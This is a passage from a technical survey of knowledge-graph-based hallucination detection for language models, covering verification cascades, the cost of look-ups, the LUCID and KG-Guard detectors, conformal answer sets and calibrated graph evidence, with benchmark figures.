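Both triggers have limitations. The second compares exact names, so it treats "NYC" and "New York City" as different entities, which can cause an unnecessary search. The corpus also has no useful counts for people or events that became known after it was collected. A more serious problem for catching confident errors is that two names can often appear together even when the claim linking them is false. Tokyo and the Summer Olympics often appear together, so a model that wrongly named Tokyo as the latest host would probably pass the check.

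Using a subject's rarity to decide when to look something up may also work less well with a knowledge graph than with text, because public graphs tend to cover rare subjects worst and many look-ups would return "not found".

### Cost and delay

Uncertainty-first always needs fewer look-ups, but it isn't always cheaper. In the example, source-first needs 1,000 look-ups and 500 uncertainty scores, while uncertainty-first needs 300 look-ups and 1,000 scores. If a look-up costs g and an uncertainty score costs u, the totals are

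source-first: 1,000g + 500u

uncertainty-first: 300g + 1,000u

Checking the source first takes less compute when u is more than 1.4 times g. Token probabilities need almost no extra compute once the model has written its answer, so using them to check uncertainty first reduces total compute by about 70%. With sampling, if each score needs ten more answers from a large model and each look-up is a query to a local graph, checking the source first can both take less compute and be better at catching errors. The compute counted for a look-up must include turning the claim into a triple and matching its names, which often takes a language-model call.

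Delay follows a similar pattern. A source-first system can look up all the claims in an answer at once, so the user waits for the slowest look-up and then for the uncertainty scores of any claims the look-ups didn't settle. Starting both checks together removes the second wait, but the system then also scores claims that the look-ups would have settled. Deep search is harder to speed up because each round of queries depends on the last.

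The checks can run in more than two stages. Liu proposes starting with token entropy, which needs no extra computation, and moving to checks that need more computation only when necessary, with a graph query as one of the later stages. In that design, 57% of queries stop at the first stage. But the main evidence that the design improves accuracy comes from arithmetic problems, and Liu calls it exploratory.

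A cascade can also save money within the evidence check. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a system that compares claims with retrieved documents. A small entailment model accepts a claim if it finds support with more than 99% confidence, and a language model judges the rest. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) reports that, on a set of summaries, using a very cheap score first and sending only 10% of the inputs to an expensive detector kept most of that detector's accuracy.

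Savings like these don't prove that the gate picks the right claims to pass on. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested a cascade on 495 claims, checking each against supplied text. A cheap classifier handled the claims it was confident about and passed about a third to GPT-6 Astra. The cascade cost $2.92 per 1,000 claims, compared with $8.93 for GPT-6 Astra alone, with about the same balanced accuracy (74.1% against 73.8%). But sending the same share of claims to GPT-6 Astra at random worked just as well. The cascade also approved 19% of the unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra alone approved 14%. Anyone building a cascade should therefore compare its gate with random selection, and count missed errors separately from overall accuracy.

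### Random look-ups of confident claims

An uncertainty-first system gets no feedback on the claims it skips, so its records can show few errors while confident errors get through. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured this kind of gap between recorded and real errors on school mathematics problems. A small model wrote solutions, and GPT-4o mini accepted or rejected them without seeing the correct answers. After each round, the researchers trained the small model on corrections to its rejected solutions. The system's error rate stayed near 3% by GPT-4o mini's judgments, but the real rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

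The gate missed a larger share of wrong answers when they came from stronger models. GPT-4o mini, acting as the gate, accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion, probably because the stronger model's mistakes were more convincing. Although this gate was a second model rather than an uncertainty estimate, the system never rechecks accepted answers with either kind of gate.

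One remedy is to look up a random sample of the confident claims. In the 1,000-claim example, the model is sure of 700 claims, of which 60 are false. A sample of 70 would include about six false claims, of which the graph would contradict three. That is about 23 look-ups for each error caught, which is no more efficient than source-first. Rajput and colleagues also found random audits weak in a simulation where the audited errors went back into training. Auditing 40% of the items lowered the final error rate only from 25% to 22%, because most audits fell on items that the verifier already judged well.

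Random look-ups are more useful for measuring how often confident claims are wrong. With 300 look-ups, the graph would settle about 150 claims and contradict about 13 of them, an error rate of 9%, give or take 4 or 5 percentage points. If the rate is that high, the operator can switch to source-first, or look up all confident claims of the riskiest kinds, such as who currently holds an office. The estimate covers only claims that the graph can settle. The other 150 would come back as "not found", and a person would have to check some of them against another source, since errors could be more common among them.

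## What if the answer itself was drawn from a knowledge graph?

Many systems use a knowledge graph before the model answers rather than afterwards. They fetch triples related to the question and add them to the prompt, and the model bases its answer on them. Such a system has both kinds of signal, because the triples are outside evidence and the model's probabilities, repeated answers and attention weights help show how it used them.

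A system that draws its answers from a knowledge graph can still hallucinate. The software may fetch the wrong triples, and the model may ignore the right ones or combine them wrongly. In one case, a model had to name a business conference sponsored by PLS Inc. The triples identified MarketMakers as one, but the model chose Dealmakers Expo, another event the company sponsors, because "it sounds like a business-focused event".

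### Faithful to the graph or true?

Checking the answer against the same graph tests only whether the answer is faithful to the graph, so it can't catch errors in the graph itself. If an outdated graph still lists Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics, the check would accept the false answer "Tokyo" and reject the correct answer "Paris" if the model ignored the triple and answered from memory.

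Even with a correct graph, an answer that follows from the triples may be wrong. Jwa and colleagues built a check that predicts which relations a question asks about, based on similar training questions, then follows them through the graph. For "who did vladimir lenin marry?", the path leads to Nadezhda Krupskaya. When the check passed, the answer it derived was right 81.5% of the time on WebQSP and 62.1% on ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ). Some errors occur because a path can exist in the graph but answer a different question.

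Accepting only questions whose path led to exactly one answer raised these figures to 89.8% and 95.9%, but kept only 17.6% and 4.9% of the questions. The number of answers is therefore a rough uncertainty estimate from the graph rather than the model.

The stored answers that benchmarks use to score systems may also be wrong. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) found that WebQSP lists Ollanta Humala as Peru's president "now", although he left office in 2016. A model that names the current president would be marked wrong.

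### LUCID: attention and graph structure

*Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* introduces LUCID, a detector that combines a signal from inside the model with the structure of the fetched graph. To test it, two people independently labelled answers from three graph-based systems (Readi, ToG and StructGPT) on three question sets, and a third expert settled disagreements. They counted an answer as hallucinated if any statement in it conflicted with the facts or the fetched triples, or lacked support from either one. Taken literally, this rule makes both "Tokyo" and "Paris" hallucinations in the Olympic example, so the labels mix truth with faithfulness to the triples. On average, 29.65% of the answers were hallucinated.

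LUCID works in four steps:

1. It measures how much attention the model paid to each entity and relation while writing the answer, separately for every layer and attention head.
2. It computes how similar each relation is in meaning to the question.
3. A graph neural network, which lets linked entities exchange information, combines these numbers over the fetched triples.
4. The network adds up the results for all the entities and outputs a probability of hallucination.

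The researchers compared LUCID with 15 other methods, ten of them general detectors and five designed for answers based on retrieved text. The table shows AUROCs for a selection of these methods. The first three columns are for ToG, and the last is the average over all nine combinations of system and question set. ReDeEP estimates whether the model relied on the supplied material or on its memory, and TruLens measures how well the supplied material supports the answer.

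| Method | GrailQA | WebQSP | QALD-10 | Average of nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.631 | 0.642 | 0.684 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment model | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.696 | 0.734 |
| TruLens | 0.725 | 0.677 | 0.734 | 0.727 |
| ReDeEP, by passage | 0.754 | 0.719 | 0.764 | 0.748 |
| LUCID | 0.771 | 0.737 | 0.783 | 0.775 |

LUCID beats perplexity by 0.06 to 0.14 on ToG, but it leads the best of the 15 methods on each question set by only 0.01 to 0.02. It has the highest AUROC in six of the nine combinations. The paper's claim that LUCID wins everywhere refers to an average of accuracy, AUROC and correlation.

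Some of LUCID's lead may come from training rather than from the graph. LUCID was trained on labelled answers to CWQ questions, while perplexity and SelfCheckGPT need no labels. CWQ also extends questions from WebQSP, so the WebQSP test may not be entirely new to LUCID. However, LUCID's training answers all came from Readi, and it still worked on answers from ToG and StructGPT.

LUCID's scores were also useful for deciding which questions to send to a larger model. Qwen2.5 7B answered an average of 61.1% of questions correctly, and Qwen3 235B answered 69.4%. Sending the larger model only the questions whose answers LUCID flagged as suspicious gave 68.5%, at about 45% of the cost of using that model for everything. This closed about nine tenths of the gap between the two models, while sending a random 45% of the questions should close a little under half.

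Attention contributed most to LUCID's results. The earlier paper *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) suggests why it might be informative. On film questions that needed only one triple, Llama 2 7B hallucinated more when its attention concentrated on the shortest path between the question and the answer, and when its hidden states had little similarity to the relevant triples. But the experiment used the correct answers to select the triples on that path, and a working detector wouldn't have those answers.

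### KG-Guard: learning one system's mistakes

KG-Guard, by Sawczyn and colleagues, separately estimates the probability that each entity in an answer is hallucinated, without access to the answering model's internals. It treats the fetched triples as a graph. Each entity starts with an embedding of its name and two markers, showing whether it appears in the question and whether the model gave it as an answer. An extra node represents the question and links to the entities in it. A small graph network passes information along the graph's links. For each proposed answer, a classifier then combines the network's output with the question's embedding to produce the estimate.

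The network has about 2.5 million trainable parameters, on top of a fixed text encoder of about 355 million for the English question sets. Most of the answers on CWQ and the Polish set PUGG were wrong, so flagging every answer already gives a high F1, and the network's F1 was only slightly higher. The area under the precision-recall curve is clearer evidence that KG-Guard learned something on these sets. It was 94.2% on CWQ and 90.0% on PUGG, compared with about 72% for guessing.

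The graph mattered most on WebQSP, where a version of the detector that saw only the question had an F1 of 70.8, compared with about 82 for the full detector. On PUGG, the question-only version reached 81.7, so a large part of the score there came from recognising which questions the model tends to get wrong.

KG-Guard also learns which wrong answers a particular system tends to give. When Sawczyn and colleagues instead trained the same network to recognise correct answers in the graph, with the same number of examples, F1 fell from 84.3 to 71.3 on PUGG and from 87.4 to 81.7 on CWQ, though it hardly changed on WebQSP. They therefore train a separate detector for each combination of answering model, retrieval method and question-answering system. Each detector in the main test needed between about 5,500 and 33,000 answers, which they labelled by comparing the system's output with the benchmark's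 answers.

*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) built graphs from the questions, retrieved passages and claims for 5,767 answers by six models. The results again varied by model, with the graphs' consistency being a useful sign of hallucination for some model families but not for others.

KG-Guard's verdicts can also improve the answers. When Llama 4 Scout received feedback on which of its answers looked wrong and retried up to five times, the share of questions with exactly the right set of answers rose by about 17 percentage points on each question set. Retrying can't help if the right answer is missing from the fetched triples, because the system doesn't search the graph again.

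### Returning a set of answers

LUCID and KG-Guard score an answer after the system produces it. Another approach measures uncertainty while the system searches the graph. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers large enough to contain a correct one at a rate the user chooses.

Suppose software scores each candidate answer by how badly it fits the question. On nine calibration questions with known answers, the right answers score

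0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.80

For n calibration questions and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the score at this position, rounded up:

(n + 1) × (1 − α) = 10 × 0.8 = 8

The eighth score is 0.45. If a new question has the candidates Paris (0.12), Tokyo (0.40) and London (0.70), the system returns Paris and Tokyo.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new question resembles the other nine, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. For eight of the ten ranks, that score is at or below the threshold, so the set contains the right answer at least 80% of the time. This holds even if the scores are poor, but the sets are then larger.

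The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new question could swap places with any calibration question without changing the statistics. Calibrating on famous people and then asking about obscure ones would break this assumption. *URAG* (2026) points out that entropy offers no such guarantee, because it would stay the same if the right and wrong answers swapped probabilities.

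*Towards Trustworthy Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal prediction to a knowledge graph with a system called UAG. Starting from the entities in the question, UAG uses one threshold to decide which links to follow and another to decide which entities to keep as candidates. Llama 3 8B then writes an answer from the paths, and a third threshold keeps the candidates that resemble this answer. If each of the three steps can lose the right answer 10% of the time, the whole system can lose it up to 30% of the time, so UAG searches for a combination of three error rates that keeps the total error rate within the limit.

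| Question set | Allowed error | Sets with a right answer | Average answers per set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebQSP | 10% | 92.3% | 68.6 |
| WebQSP | 20% | 83.1% | 17.9 |
| CWQ | 20% | 81.4% | 140 |
| CWQ | 40% | 61.0% | 30.1 |

UAG met its targets, but a set of 140 answers is too large to help anyone choose one. It would also be a weak hallucination check, because the set would include many wrong answers.

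A set can also contain every benchmark answer and still be incomplete. For the religions practised in Indonesia, UAG returned the benchmark's four answers (Catholicism, Hinduism, Protestantism and Islam) along with a book title and an alias for Sanskrit. Neither list included Buddhism, which Indonesia also officially recognises.

UAG's formal guarantee has two problems. First, Ni and colleagues replaced the standard correction for testing many combinations of error rates with a shortcut. Second, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformal Path Reasoning* that setting thresholds link by link breaks exchangeability, because each threshold affects which entities the next step can reach. If a search for where the director of *Inception* studied drops Christopher Nolan at the first link, it can't reach his university at the second. Lin, Zhou and colleagues instead score whole paths and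 calibrate once per question. They report 45% higher coverage and 52% smaller sets on average than earlier conformal methods.

### Calibrating the evidence and then the answer

DoublyCal, from Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Calibration*, gives the model a confidence score for each piece of graph evidence. Suppose the question is the name of Snoopy's brother. Following "sibling of" from Snoopy leads to Spike and Belle, and only Spike is right. The confidence of a path is

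(0.5 + number of right candidates) / (1 + number of candidates)

which gives 1.5/3 = 0.5. Adding the condition that the sibling is male leaves only Spike and raises the confidence to 1.5/2 = 0.75. The added constants keep a path with a single candidate from getting a confidence of 0 or 1.

This calculation requires the right answer, so it works only on training questions. Lu and colleagues used the results to train a small model, based on Llama 2 7B, to generate paths for new questions and estimate the confidence of each path. The main model receives the paths and these estimates, then outputs an answer and its own confidence.

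The table shows results on WebQSP with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the main model. F1 here measures how closely the answers match the benchmark's, not how well a detector finds hallucinations. RoG and SubgraphRAG are earlier systems that supply graph evidence without confidence scores.

| System | F1 | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No graph | 44.6 | 0.277 |
| RoG | 67.1 | 0.196 |
| SubgraphRAG | 77.3 | 0.111 |
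| DoublyCal | 76.7 | 0.045 |
| DoublyCal without evidence confidence | 75.8 | 0.206 |
| DoublyCal's evidence alone, without the main model | 67.8 | 0.213 |

The last three rows are the best evidence in this setting for combining the two signals. The model's stated confidence and the evidence confidence were both poorly calibrated on their own, but showing the model the evidence confidence cut its calibration error by more than three quarters and hardly changed its answers. On the harder CWQ questions, DoublyCal's calibration error was still 0.179, compared with 0.274 for RoG.

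However, good calibration doesn't prove that DoublyCal can pick out the wrong answers, and Lu and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would test this.

One of the paper's examples also shows how a benchmark's labels can make a correct answer count as an error. Asked where George W. Bush lived as a child, the model answered "Connecticut" with a confidence of 0.3 when using DoublyCal, and "Midland" with a confidence of 1.0 when using SubgraphRAG. Bush did grow up in Midland, Texas, but the paper presents that answer as an overconfident error because the benchmark lists only New Haven, his birthplace.

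It's also unclear how generally models can use such scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Graph Retrieval Methods and Their Use in LLM Question-Answering*, Rich's 2025 MIT thesis, gave models uncertainty scores for the fetched triples and found that the models usually couldn't reason effectively with them. Uncertainty along the paths still correlated with whether the answers were right, so it may be safer to combine the signals in a separate classifier than in the model's prompt.

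### Why open questions are harder

These methods benefit from a short list of possible answers. In KG-Guard's main tests, the model had to answer with entities from the fetched triples or decline to answer. Conformal methods also need the right answer to be among the candidates. When Ni and colleagues tested conformal methods that relied only on the model's own generated answers, none could reach an error rate below 35%.

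*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) estimates the lowest error rate that a given number of samples can support. If the samples for 30% of questions never include the right answer, no threshold can achieve 80% coverage. A graph has the same limit when the fetched triples don't contain the answer.

Many open questions have no list of candidate answers. Sui, He and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, tested models on questions such as how Alexander the Great and Aristotle were related and why it mattered. The answers are paragraphs, so KG-Guard has no single entity to classify. Supplying triples from DBpedia generally reduced hallucinations, even after the researchers deliberately corrupted part of the graph. This supports giving models graph evidence, but it doesn't test whether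 a detector can find the errors that remain. The researchers also chose questions that DBpedia could help answer, and it may not help with a user's questions.

An answer can mix claims from the graph with claims from the model's memory. A triple may support the claim that Aristotle taught Alexander, but high confidence in that triple is no evidence for a claim about how the lessons shaped Alexander's empire. A detector would first have to identify which claims rest on the retrieved triples, then judge the others using the model's uncertainty or another source.
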